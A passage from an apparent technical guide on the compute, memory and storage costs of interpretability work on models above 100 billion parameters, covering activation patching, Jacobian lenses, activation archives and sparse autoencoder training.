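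|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalization steps | 4 | 4 |
| Input to the query, key and value matrices | 2 | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6 | 2.25 |
| Attention result, before its output matrix | 2 | 2 |
| Input to the MLP | 2 | 0 |
| MLP inner vectors, before the nonlinearity | 8 | 13 |
| MLP inner vector, after the nonlinearity | 8 | 0 |
| Dropout masks | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 21.25 |

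When the weights are frozen, inputs needed only for the weight gradients don't have to be stored. Llama also saves memory by not using dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero, and by using eight key-value heads, which makes the keys and values much smaller. But its MLP needs more memory than the older design, because it computes two inner vectors of 53,248 entries each and multiplies them together, while the older design has one vector of 4*d* entries.

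The attention term, 5*as*/*d*, comes from the tables of attention weights, which have one entry for every pair of tokens in every head. For Llama at 2,048 tokens it equals 80, more than twice the rest of the formula. FlashAttention removes this term by recomputing the tables in small blocks during the backward pass. It still needs the attention result, so that row stays at 2 with frozen weights.

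For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, Llama's 126 layers therefore need

34 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 126 = 144 GB

without the attention tables, or 482 GB with them. The count for frozen weights gives 90 GB. Ordinary research code often keeps extra copies, for example by computing normalization in 32-bit precision and saving one of the MLP's vectors both before and after its nonlinearity. Those copies raise 21.25 to about 32, so 144 GB is a reasonable figure to plan with. A similar count for V3 gives roughly 34 GB. V3 is less than half as wide as Llama and has half as many layers, but its queries, keys and values are several times wider than its residual stream.

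All these figures grow in proportion to the number of tokens, except those for the attention tables, which grow with the square of the sequence length.

### Activation checkpointing

Activation checkpointing saves only the residual stream at the start of each layer. During the backward pass, the software reruns the last layer from its checkpoint to recover the intermediate values, computes the gradients and discards the values. It then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn. The checkpoints take 2 × *s* × *b* × *d* bytes per layer, which totals 8.5 GB for Llama and 1.8 GB for V3 at 2,048 tokens. The intermediate values of the layer being recomputed add about 1 GB for Llama.

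Recomputing activations during the backward pass requires an additional forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30% to 40% more time in training. The proportion is higher with frozen weights because the backward pass takes less compute. One forward and one backward pass become two forward passes and one backward, or about 50% more compute. At the speed Meta reached in training, a 2,048-token sequence would take eight H200s about 1.6 seconds instead of 1.0, a difference that hardly matters for a few hundred prompts.

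Whether a run needs checkpointing also depends on how the software splits the model. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps a full copy of the residual stream and everything else that has the model's full width. With Llama loaded in BF16 across eight H200s and 5 GB per GPU set aside for working memory, each GPU has about 34 GB left.

| Llama 405B, one sequence of 2,048 tokens | One copy of every value | On each of eight GPUs, tensor parallelism |
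|---|---|---|
| Original formula, with attention tables | 482 GB | 97 GB |
| Original formula, with FlashAttention | 144 GB | 55 GB |
| Frozen weights, with FlashAttention | 90 GB | 26 GB |
| One checkpoint per layer | 8.5 GB | 8.5 GB |

The duplicates raise the memory needed on each of the eight GPUs from 18 GB (144 GB divided by eight) to 55 GB. Sequence parallelism, which Korthikanti and colleagues introduced, removes them by giving each GPU different tokens for the parts of the layer that tensor parallelism doesn't split. Checkpointing is simpler and leaves room for three sequences at a time.

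Pipeline parallelism also avoids the duplicates, since each GPU stores values only for its own layers. Training software loses much of this memory saving because it keeps several batches in progress at once. A researcher who sends one batch at a time keeps the full saving, but seven of the eight GPUs are idle at any moment.

Checkpointing runs each layer twice, so a hook that adds activations to a list may record them twice. A hook that changes an activation has to make exactly the same change both times, or the gradients won't match the computation that produced the output.

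### Obstacles above 100 billion parameters

Inference engines such as vLLM are of little use for backpropagation, because many of their fast operations have no backward version and they overwrite values that a backward pass would need. The alternatives are slower research code and, for models it hosts, NDIF, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed to compute gradients too.

Low-precision weights are harder to use in a backward pass because the software for multiplying by FP8 or 4-bit weights often works only in the forward direction. The simplest solution is to convert the whole model to BF16. For V3, this requires renting eight B200s instead of eight H200s, which costs 73% more.

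Keeping the weights compressed in memory and expanding them only while a layer needs them takes less memory. Expanded to BF16, the experts in one V3 layer take 22.6 GB, or 2.8 GB on each of eight GPUs. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents this approach for Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model of about 950 billion parameters from Thinking Machines. Inkling's 4-bit weights take a little over 500 GB and fit on eight H200s, whereas BF16 weights would take 1.9 TB. The developers had to write the expansion step themselves so that gradients could pass through it.

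Some FP8 code also rounds the activations before each multiplication. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the backward pass has to treat the rounding as if it were absent.

Expert routing causes an error that better software cannot remove. A small change to an activation usually does not change which experts the gating network chooses, so the gradient is calculated with the token's current experts. If patching an activation would send the token to other experts, the gradient leaves out the effect of that switch. Gradients can still pass through the weights that the gating network gives to the chosen experts, but some researchers block them there too. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides two kinds of lenses for a model of about 280 billion parameters, one with standard gradients and one with the router frozen.

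The memory needed for scores over the vocabulary is easy to overlook. Training code often stores each score in four bytes, so the scores for 2,048 tokens take 1.05 GB for Llama, and their gradients take the same amount. Attribution patching usually needs scores only at the last token, which take half a megabyte. A Jacobian lens needs none because it starts from the residual stream. End-to-end SAE fine-tuning compares predictions at every token, so it needs the scores for all of them. Vocabulary scores also dominate memory use for the trained lenses in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026), although the lenses' gradients do not pass through the model's layers.

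### Patching every site or estimating with gradients

Activation patching tests whether an activation caused an answer. The researcher runs two similar prompts with different answers, such as a sentence about Paris and the same sentence about Rome, and saves the activations. They then rerun the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second. The change in the output score is the effect of that activation. Each activation tested requires one forward pass.

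In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion MLP neuron sites across a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The estimates below are for one pair of 128-token prompts on Llama 405B, based on Meta's training speed and the median H200 price.

| Sites tested | Forward passes | H200-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer and token | 16,128 | 1.2 | $5 |
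| Every attention head and token | 2.06 million | 149 | $685 |
| Every entry of the MLPs' inner vectors | 859 million | 61,800 | $285,000 |

These best cases assume the researcher runs many patched copies of the prompt together to keep the GPUs busy. Reusing the unchanged outputs of the layers before each patch could save up to half of the GPU time. Doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the GPU time, since there are twice as many sites to patch and each pass takes twice as long.

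Attribution patching estimates all the effects in the table with two forward passes and one backward pass, or about a tenth of a second of compute on the same eight GPUs. If *a* is an activation, *δ* is the change that patching would make to it and *M* is the output score, the estimate is

effect ≈ ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ*.

This approximates the rest of the model as linear around *a*. The approximation is hardly worth using for the residual stream, because exact patching is already practical even at 405 billion parameters. It becomes important for attention heads when results are averaged over many prompts, and it is the only realistic option for individual neurons.

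Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can miss important sites. In the first, an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a small change to a query or key makes almost no difference and the gradient is close to zero. Patching changes the query or key by much more, which may move the head's attention to other tokens. Their correction recalculates the attention weights with the patched queries and keys before using the gradient, and adds less compute than two forward passes.

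In the other case, an activation affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either one can make the estimate far too low. The correction repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the results. For Llama, that means 126 backward passes, which would take only a few seconds for a short prompt.

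Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched site. They write the exact effect as

effect = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + a remainder,

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the score and describes how the gradient itself changes. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse. Adding the second-order term for the whole network, in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

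This correction is less attractive for a very large model. For each component, it takes about three times as long as one backward pass, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The ratio that Zhang and Wang use to flag unreliable estimates contains the same second-order term, so computing it takes no less compute. For a short list of candidates, direct patching seems better, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it after using gradients to rank the sites.

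Second derivatives also rule out FlashAttention. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses ordinary attention code for this reason. With Llama, the saved attention weights would take 0.5 GB for a 128-token prompt and 135 GB for a 2,048-token prompt.

Changing the rules of the backward pass takes much less compute. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients that limit how errors build up from layer to layer, and keeps the same number of passes. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. This is the most striking result in the paper, and the model has under a billion parameters.

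Zhang and Wang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Kramár and colleagues' most detailed comparison uses the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The accuracy of the estimates in a 126-layer model is therefore an open question. A researcher can check it by patching a few hundred sites, including some that rank low in the gradient estimates, because patching only the top-ranked sites cannot reveal important sites that the method missed.

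### The cost of a Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers because they represent information differently from the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer ℓ it uses a matrix

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ,

which describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the residual stream at the end of the model, for the same token and later ones. Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ and then applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

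The matrix has *d* rows, and each row takes one backward pass. The software sets the gradient to 1 for one entry of the final residual stream and to 0 for the others, then runs backward. A single pass gives that row for every layer at once. Repeating this for all *d* entries and averaging over tokens and prompts gives the complete set of matrices, at a cost of about

2 × active parameters × tokens per prompt × *d* × number of prompts

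operations. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Their lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, a trained alternative, with 10 prompts, and improved only modestly after that. The documentation for their code, *jacobian-lens*, considers about 100 prompts usable. At Meta's training speed, 100 prompts would take 118 H200-hours for Llama, or about $540, and 4.7 for V3.

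The software can process several rows together by putting copies of the prompt in one batch. Sixteen copies of a 128-token prompt contain 2,048 tokens, so they need about the same memory as one sequence of that length. Llama needs 1,024 such batches per prompt. In 32-bit precision, the finished matrices take 135 GB for Llama and 12.5 GB for V3, and the software can accumulate them in CPU memory.

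Few published reports of gradient-based analysis of models above 100 billion parameters state the hardware used and the running time. The two most useful both describe Jacobian lenses on mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Prompts | GPUs | GPU-hours per prompt | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, estimate | 100 | 8 H200 | 1.2 | 118 |
| DeepSeek V3, estimate | 100 | 8 H200 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
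| Inkling, measured | 250 | 16 H200 | 1.2 | 298 |
| Kimi K3, measured | 14 | 8 B300 per prompt | 42 | 592 |

The Inkling run cost about $1,370 at the median price. It processed 64 rows at a time, so each prompt took 96 backward passes and 526 seconds on eight GPUs. That is about 1,500 tokens per second, compared with an ideal 43,000 for V3. Inkling may use more parameters per token than V3, but the gap is so large that the estimate for V3 is probably far too optimistic for research code. A V3 lens could easily take 100 GPU-hours.

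Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, reports that the K3 lens took 7,168 backward evaluations for each short passage, at about 2.6 seconds each. Each of Inkling's took less than a tenth of a second, partly because of batching. K3 is only about three times as large as Inkling, so much of the difference probably comes from software. Even at the B200's median price, the K3 lens would have cost about $4,700.

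Neither report gives peak GPU memory. There seem to be no comparable measurements for a dense model of Llama's size, or for attribution patching on any model above 100 billion parameters. The time for such a run can be estimated by timing one prompt and multiplying by the number of prompts.

Using fewer prompts is the easiest way to reduce the compute needed. The Inkling developers fitted two lenses on separate halves of their data, and the lenses were almost identical on a standard similarity measure, with a median of 0.997 across layers. By that measure, 125 prompts would have been enough.

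A researcher who wants to watch for only a few words can reduce the computation much further. Starting the backward pass from a word's output vector gives the lens direction for that word at every layer, so 100 words take 100 backward passes per prompt instead of the 16,384 needed for Llama.

Random projections reduce the number of passes without choosing words in advance. Each backward pass starts from a random mixture of all the entries, and averaging the results of many passes approximates the full matrix. *jspace-lenses* provides lenses for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, fitted with 32 projections on each of 1,000 prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, those 32 projections replace 4,096 passes per prompt. If the mixtures use random signs, the relative error they add to the matrix is about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the model's width and *n* is the total number of projections.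 With 32,000 projections, the error is 36% at the 8-billion-parameter model's width of 4,096 and 72% at Llama 405B's width. Reducing Llama's error to 36% would take four times as many projections, or about 9 H200-hours at Meta's speed, compared with 118 for the full calculation with 100 prompts.

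## Storing activations on disk

The disk space that saved activations take up is

*bytes* = *N* × *d* × *L* × *S* × *b*

*N* is the number of tokens, *d* is the width, *L* is the number of layers saved and *b* is the bytes per value. *S* is the number of sites per layer, where a site is a place inside the layer such as the residual stream or the MLP output. If a site's vectors differ in length from those of the residual stream, their length replaces *d*.

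The next table gives the space for the residual stream alone, in BF16.

| Tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, one layer | Llama 3.1 405B, all 126 layers | DeepSeek V3, one layer | DeepSeek V3, all 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.33 TB | 41 TB | 0.14 TB | 8.7 TB |
| 1 billion | 33 TB | 4.1 PB | 14 TB | 0.87 PB |
| 8 billion | 262 TB | 33 PB | 115 TB | 7.0 PB |

Ten million tokens is plenty for most probes, but sparse autoencoders need more. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* puts the requirement at tens of millions of tokens for small models and billions for a model with a trillion parameters. At $23 per terabyte-month, storing one layer's activations for 8 billion tokens costs about $6,000 a month for Llama and $2,600 for V3. Saving every layer raises the monthly cost to $760,000 for Llama and $161,000 for V3.

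Some methods need activations from more than one site per layer. A cross-layer transcoder is trained on both the input and the output of every MLP, so *S* is 2 and each token takes 8.3 MB for Llama or 1.7 MB for V3.

V3's activations in BF16 take up 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token per layer. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about a seventieth of V3's parameters, has a width of 3,584, so its activations take up the same space in 32-bit precision. The best-documented large archive of activations came from Gemma 2 9B, so the archive's figures for a single layer also apply to V3 in BF16.

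### Google DeepMind's archives

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Most were for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where they covered three sites in every layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The researchers first ran the models and saved the activations to hard drives in files of 10 to 20 GiB, then trained the autoencoders on the saved activations.

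Gemma Scope stored all activations as 32-bit values. At 8 billion tokens, one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB (110 TB). With 42 layers and three sites, there were 126 sets for the 9B model, plus 78 smaller ones for the 2B model, or about 17 PiB in total. Longer runs, some layers of Gemma 2 27B and a reserve of extra tokens brought the archive to about 20 PiB (22.5 PB). At the object storage price used here, storing that much would cost $518,000 a month.

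The data also had to be read quickly. A sparse autoencoder is a very small network, so each training step is short and needs thousands of new vectors. Training one on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. The team trained several autoencoders with different settings on each site and layer, and reading the data separately for each would have multiplied the traffic.

Lieberum and colleagues solved this with shared data servers. Each server kept an in-memory buffer of batches from one contiguous slice of the data for a site and layer, and constantly refreshed it from disk. All the training jobs for that site and layer requested batches from the same servers, so one disk read could supply many jobs. Because jobs ran at different speeds and some crashed or lost their machines, each job kept a list of the batches it had already used, and the servers could go through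 the data again for a job that had fallen behind. As a result, the autoencoders didn't all see the same data in the same order, which the team accepted for the extra speed.

Much larger models need a similar read rate if the dictionary size and GPUs stay the same, because the bytes in an activation and the arithmetic for training on it both grow in proportion to the model's width. With 131,072 latents and Meta's training speed, one H100 would read about 0.5 GB per second for either Llama or V3. Eight would read 4 GB per second, which may be too fast for ordinary network storage.

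The successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), stored about 110 PB, about five times as much. It covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Storage would cost $2.5 million a month at the same price, although Google's own costs are presumably lower. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes a suite that covers every layer of five models, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, which helps explain the growth.

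McDougall and colleagues note that when a dictionary reads several layers at once, its input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers. For a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 405B, a batch of 4,096 tokens would be 34 GB, compared with 134 MB for an autoencoder on one layer.

Storing activations from three sites in every layer of Llama 405B for 8 billion tokens, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 2, would take 99 PB in BF16. Doing the same for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 30 PB.

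### Storing, regenerating or streaming

A researcher who expects to use the same activations more than once can store them on disk, or delete them and rerun the model when needed. The researcher can also stream them, which means training the dictionary while the model runs, without writing the activations to disk.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, but this mostly doesn't hold at late-2026 rental prices. They expected the relationship to hold in general, though they noted that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure.

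The number of tokens cancels out of the comparison, because storage and compute both grow in proportion to it. Storage costs as much as one regeneration after

*days* = (2 × *A* × *p*) / (*F* × *d* × *L* × *S* × *b* × *q*)

where *A* is the number of active parameters, *F* is the number of operations a GPU performs in an hour, *p* is the price of a GPU-hour and *q* is the price of storing one byte for a day. The table uses H200s at $4.61 an hour, Meta's training speed and object storage.

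| Cost per billion tokens | Llama, one layer | Llama, all layers | V3, one layer | V3, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing for 10 days | $251 | $31,700 | $110 | $6,700 |
| Storing for 100 days | $2,510 | $317,000 | $1,100 | $67,000 |
| Regenerating once | $2,590 | $2,590 | $237 | $237 |
| Time until the costs are equal | 103 days | 20 hours | 22 days | 8.5 hours |

The claim barely holds for one layer of Llama stored for ten days. At 100 days, storage and regeneration cost about the same. For one layer of V3, storage costs about half as much as regeneration at ten days and almost five times as much at 100. If every layer is stored, regeneration becomes cheaper within a day for both models, because one forward pass produces the activations of all layers with no extra compute.

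Storing activations from three or fewer layers of Llama for a month costs less than regenerating them, but for four or more layers, regenerating is cheaper. At these speeds, even a single layer of V3 is slightly cheaper to regenerate than to store for a month.

Storage is a worse option for V3 because the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so its activations are cheap to produce relative to their size. Among dense models, storage compares better as models get larger, because the parameter count grows faster than the width. Gemma 2 9B is small and dense. At these prices, its activations for one site and layer, in 32-bit precision, cost about $59 per billion tokens to regenerate and $110 to store for ten days, so the claim fails even for the model that prompted it. Most of the difference is probably explained by Google's internal prices for disks and its own AI chips, along with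 software that may have run well below Meta's speed.

Actual speeds make storage more favorable. Goodfire saved activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. The company modified SGLang, an inference engine similar to vLLM, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. Ten machines processed three billion tokens in six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

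That works out to 159 GPU-hours per billion tokens, about three times the ideal figure for V3. If the GPUs were H200s, regenerating the activations for a billion tokens would cost $730. One layer of V3 could then stay in object storage for 67 days before regeneration became cheaper, but all 61 layers could stay for only 26 hours. A group with slower software can find its own limit in days by dividing its regeneration cost per billion tokens by the daily storage cost, which is $25 for one layer of Llama and $11 for one layer of V3.

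Goodfire gained speed partly by capturing activations on finished text instead of during generation, and by compressing them and writing them to disk in separate CPU threads. The ten machines together produced about 2 GB of activations per second, and storage has to keep up with that rate for the whole run.

Regeneration also requires getting the GPUs again, which isn't always possible at short notice, and running exactly the same model and software. Storing the activations on fast disks to train directly from them costs $80 per terabyte-month, which shortens the times in the table by a factor of 3.5. Copying 262 TB to another site over a 10-gigabit connection takes two and a half days, and cloud companies usually charge for the transfer.

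The number of training runs matters more than any of these. The table below compares five runs on 8 billion tokens within a month and counts only the cost of producing and storing the activations.

| Five training runs, 8 billion tokens | Llama, one layer | Llama, all layers | V3, one layer | V3, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store once and train five times | $26,800 | $780,000 | $4,500 | $163,000 |
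| Regenerate for each run | $104,000 | $104,000 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Stream once to all five | $20,700 | $20,700 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

Streaming is the cheapest option in every column, but only if all five runs happen at the same time. This is realistic for one layer. Eight H200s running Llama produce at most 4,000 activations per second, and a single H100 could train an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on about 15,000 per second, so two extra H100s could train all five autoencoders as fast as the activations arrive. Covering all 126 layers would mean training 630 autoencoders at once.

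Streaming also requires choosing all the settings in advance. Lieberum and colleagues recommend generating activations on the fly if possible, or if disk space or read speed is limited, but they preferred storage because they wanted to retrain autoencoders whenever they had a new idea. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a library for training cross-layer transcoders, supports both methods and finds stored activations more efficient when researchers reuse them several times.

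Storing the activations for a few weeks is usually better when researchers are studying one layer and their plan is uncertain. It makes more sense to store the text and run the model again if they are studying every layer.

### Shuffling

Neighboring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, since they share a subject, a language and much of their context. A typical training batch for a sparse autoencoder has 4,096 activations. If the software reads them in their original order from documents of 2,048 tokens, each batch covers only two documents, and each update biases the dictionary toward their subjects. Shuffling the activations gives each batch a mix from many documents.

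Software can partially shuffle activations in CPU memory before writing them, which adds no disk traffic. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. With documents of 2,048 tokens, such a bucket covers almost 500 documents, so a batch contains about eight tokens from each. A bucket takes 33 GB for Llama and 14 GB for V3, which fits in the CPU memory of any server that can run these models. McDougall and colleagues used the same method for the much larger second release.

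Shuffling a whole archive is much harder because the archive does not fit in memory. Anthropic discussed this in a 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consulting company OwnYourAI, Anthropic had to shuffle 100 TB of activations. Its first method read the entire dataset for each chunk of shuffled output and became a bottleneck lasting several days. Anthropic then switched to shuffling in several passes across many machines.

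The first method is impractical for large datasets because it reads the full dataset for every output chunk. A 100 TB dataset split into 100 GB chunks has 1,000 of them, so the method reads 100 PB. A two-pass shuffle first writes each vector to one of 1,000 piles, chosen at random, then loads each pile into memory, shuffles it and writes it out. This reads and writes the full dataset twice, for 400 TB of traffic. If the software can't write to enough piles at once, it splits each pile again in a further pass.

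A two-pass shuffle of one layer's activations for 8 billion tokens moves 1.05 PB for Llama and 0.46 PB for V3. At 10 GB per second, this takes 29 hours for Llama and 13 hours for V3. The archive also needs twice its normal space until the shuffle finishes.

It is unclear whether a full shuffle is worth the effort. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that it would not improve their results much, but did not test this systematically. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post on autoencoders for a one-layer model, reports that three runs without shuffled activations surprisingly seemed better than the runs with them, though the data loader still shuffled the documents. This is weak evidence for models above 100 billion parameters. Their activations carry much more information about the surrounding text than a one-layer model's, so activations from the same document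 probably resemble each other more. Shuffling the documents before running the model and then shuffling the activations in buckets seems a sensible default.

### Storing fewer layers

Saving four layers instead of all of them makes the archive 31 times smaller for Llama and 15 times smaller for V3. Google DeepMind made the same compromise in the first Gemma Scope, which covered only three of the 46 layers in Gemma 2 27B. For the second, McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of dictionaries on four layers per model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth.

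A researcher who saves only some layers can miss anything the model represents only between them, and cannot trace a computation from layer to layer. To choose the layers, the researcher can first save the activations from every layer for 100,000 tokens, which takes 413 GB for Llama and 87 GB for V3, and train a few probes on them. If the chosen layers are all early in the model, the forward pass can stop after the last of them, which also saves compute.

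### Storing fewer tokens

An autoencoder can train on the same activation more than once. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how many different activations an autoencoder needs when the total amount of training stays fixed. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and three training lengths. The training runs ranged from using only new activations to repeating a small set 128 times.

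Their main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. It rose quickly as the set grew, then leveled off. For training runs of 1.28 billion activations, the next table shows the smallest set they tested that came within half a percentage point of the best result. The last two columns convert its size to disk space for the larger models.

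| Latents | Explained variance, best result | Different activations needed | Space for Llama 405B | Space for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 0.7 TB | 0.3 TB |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 1.3 TB | 0.6 TB |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 2.6 TB | 1.1 TB |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 5.2 TB | 2.3 TB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 42 TB for Llama and 18 TB for V3, so repeating activations reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64. The number of different activations needed doubles when the dictionary doubles in size, and is about 1,200 per latent. If that ratio held at a million latents, an autoencoder would need about 1.3 billion different activations, or 42 TB for Llama. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a model fifty times smaller.

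The saving also depends on the text and on how much loss the researcher accepts. With 32,000 latents and a training run half as long, 40 million activations were enough for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the accepted loss doubled the number of activations needed in several cases. Koriagin and colleagues trained each autoencoder only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

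The main reason for caution is that a stored set can miss rare features. If a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens, the probability that a set of *U* independent activations never includes it is (1 − *p*)^*U*. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million, and on average it appears only twice. Repeating the set 64 times does not add new examples. Missing the feature would barely change explained variance, because such a feature contributes almost nothing to the average. Someone looking for rare behavior should therefore choose text that contains it rather than a random sample.

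Repetition also saves compute. Koriagin and colleagues compare the cost of training on entirely new activations with the cost of storing and repeating a smaller set:

*ratio* = *N*(*C*gen + *C*SAE) / (*U* × *C*gen + *N* × *C*SAE)

Here *N* is the total number of activations used in training, including repeats, *C*gen is the compute needed to generate one activation, and *C*SAE is the compute needed to train on it. With 131,072 latents and eight repetitions, the ratio is 6.6 for Llama and 4.2 for V3. The ratio is higher for Llama because generating the activations takes almost all of the compute.

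Researchers can also save disk space by storing activations for only some of the tokens the model processes. Keeping one in sixteen makes each bucket of a million activations cover sixteen times as many documents, which also helps with shuffling. But the model still has to process all the text. At Meta's speed, a billion stored tokens would cost $3,800 to generate with V3 and $41,000 with Llama, so this method suits mixture-of-experts models better. Researchers also lose the neighboring activations, which are useful for seeing how a feature changes over a sentence.

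### Lower precision

Storing the BF16 residual stream at two bytes per value loses no precision. Using 32-bit values, as the first Gemma Scope did, would double the disk space.

Lossless compression can reduce BF16 data a little further. Goodfire's 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 took about 33 TB after compression. Kimi K2 has the same width as V3, so the activations would have taken 43 TB uncompressed.

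Storing each value in one byte loses some detail. *CLT-Forge* rounds activations to 8-bit integers, with one scaling factor per layer, and then compresses them with the general-purpose program zstd. This reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6, of which rounding from 16 bits to 8 contributes a factor of two and zstd the remaining 1.8. Most of the rounded values must fall on a small number of the 256 available levels for zstd to save that much. A few very large activations may be setting the scale, so that ordinary ones are rounded too coarsely. A separate scaling factor for each token might help, and would add only a few bytes per vector.

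The harm compression does to an autoencoder is hard to measure because training is unstable even without compression. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained autoencoders on slightly different copies of the same GPT-2 activations and counted how many of the original features remained.

| Change | Features kept |
|---|---|
| One value in a million changed by the smallest possible 32-bit step | 70.5% |
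| All values rounded to FP16, another two-byte format | 60.6% |
| New random seed | 23.0% |

Only about ten percentage points of the feature loss seen after rounding to FP16 can reasonably be attributed to the rounding. The total loss is almost 40% of the features, but a change with no practical meaning loses almost 30%. A new random seed has a far larger effect than either. A claim that a compressed archive preserves some percentage of features therefore means little without such a comparison, which, according to Yeung, requires four training runs and two evaluation passes per site.

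The results were more orderly when Yeung kept the original autoencoder and gave it compressed activations. More precise formats gave latent values closer to the originals, and ranking the formats by the plain distance between the original and compressed vectors gave nearly the same order. That distance takes minutes to compute on a sample, so it is a good first check before applying an existing autoencoder or probe to stored data.

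Rotating activation vectors before compressing them to 8 bits spreads large values over many entries. In the smallest training runs, storing GPT-2's activations this way lost slightly fewer features than running the model in BF16. Researchers already accept BF16 when they run Llama or V3, so 8-bit storage with rotation may be acceptable too. But GPT-2 is a very small model, so it would be wise to test one layer before converting an archive and deleting the originals.

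### Sparse codes instead of vectors

Once a dictionary exists, a researcher can store only the latents that are active on each token and their values. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit Insights* (2025), using transcoders, which are dictionaries that reproduce what an MLP computes. With about 16,000 latents per layer, 24 million tokens took about 12 GB per layer, or 500 bytes per token, whereas the residual stream in BF16 would have taken 111 GB per layer. One pass on an A100 produced the latents and values for all layers in about five hours, and the team reused them in all later analyses.

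Sparse codes save more space for wider models, because the size of a code depends on the number of active latents and not on the model's width. With 100 active latents per token, each stored as a four-byte index and a two-byte value, a token takes 600 bytes per layer. That is 55 times less than a Llama vector and 24 times less than a V3 vector. Storing a billion tokens from every layer would take 76 TB instead of 4.1 PB for Llama, and 37 TB instead of 0.87 PB for V3.

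Sparse codes lose more information than any of the 8-bit formats. In the tests by Koriagin and colleagues, autoencoders with 32 active latents per token left 28% to 35% of the variance unexplained at the longest training length. A version with about 100 active latents still left 24%. A probe trained on the codes cannot use the missing information, and a better dictionary built later cannot recover it. The codes also cannot be used to train the first dictionary, which needs the full vectors.

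Stored latent activations work well as a searchable index, for example to find every passage in a billion tokens where a particular latent was active. The researcher can keep the token IDs alongside them, at four bytes each or 4 GB per billion tokens, and rerun the model on the few passages that need full activation vectors.

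## Training sparse dictionaries

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because many directions in a learned dictionary are meaningful, whereas individual entries of the residual stream rarely are. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE has only two layers, but at Llama 405B's width, a dictionary of a million latents has 34 billion parameters.

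### The equations

The encoder turns an activation *x* of width *d* into *M* latent values, and the decoder turns those values into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

*W*enc has *M* rows of *d* entries, and *W*dec has *M* columns of *d* entries. Each column of *W*dec is the direction of one latent. The function σ sets most latent values to zero, so only a few directions contribute to the sum.

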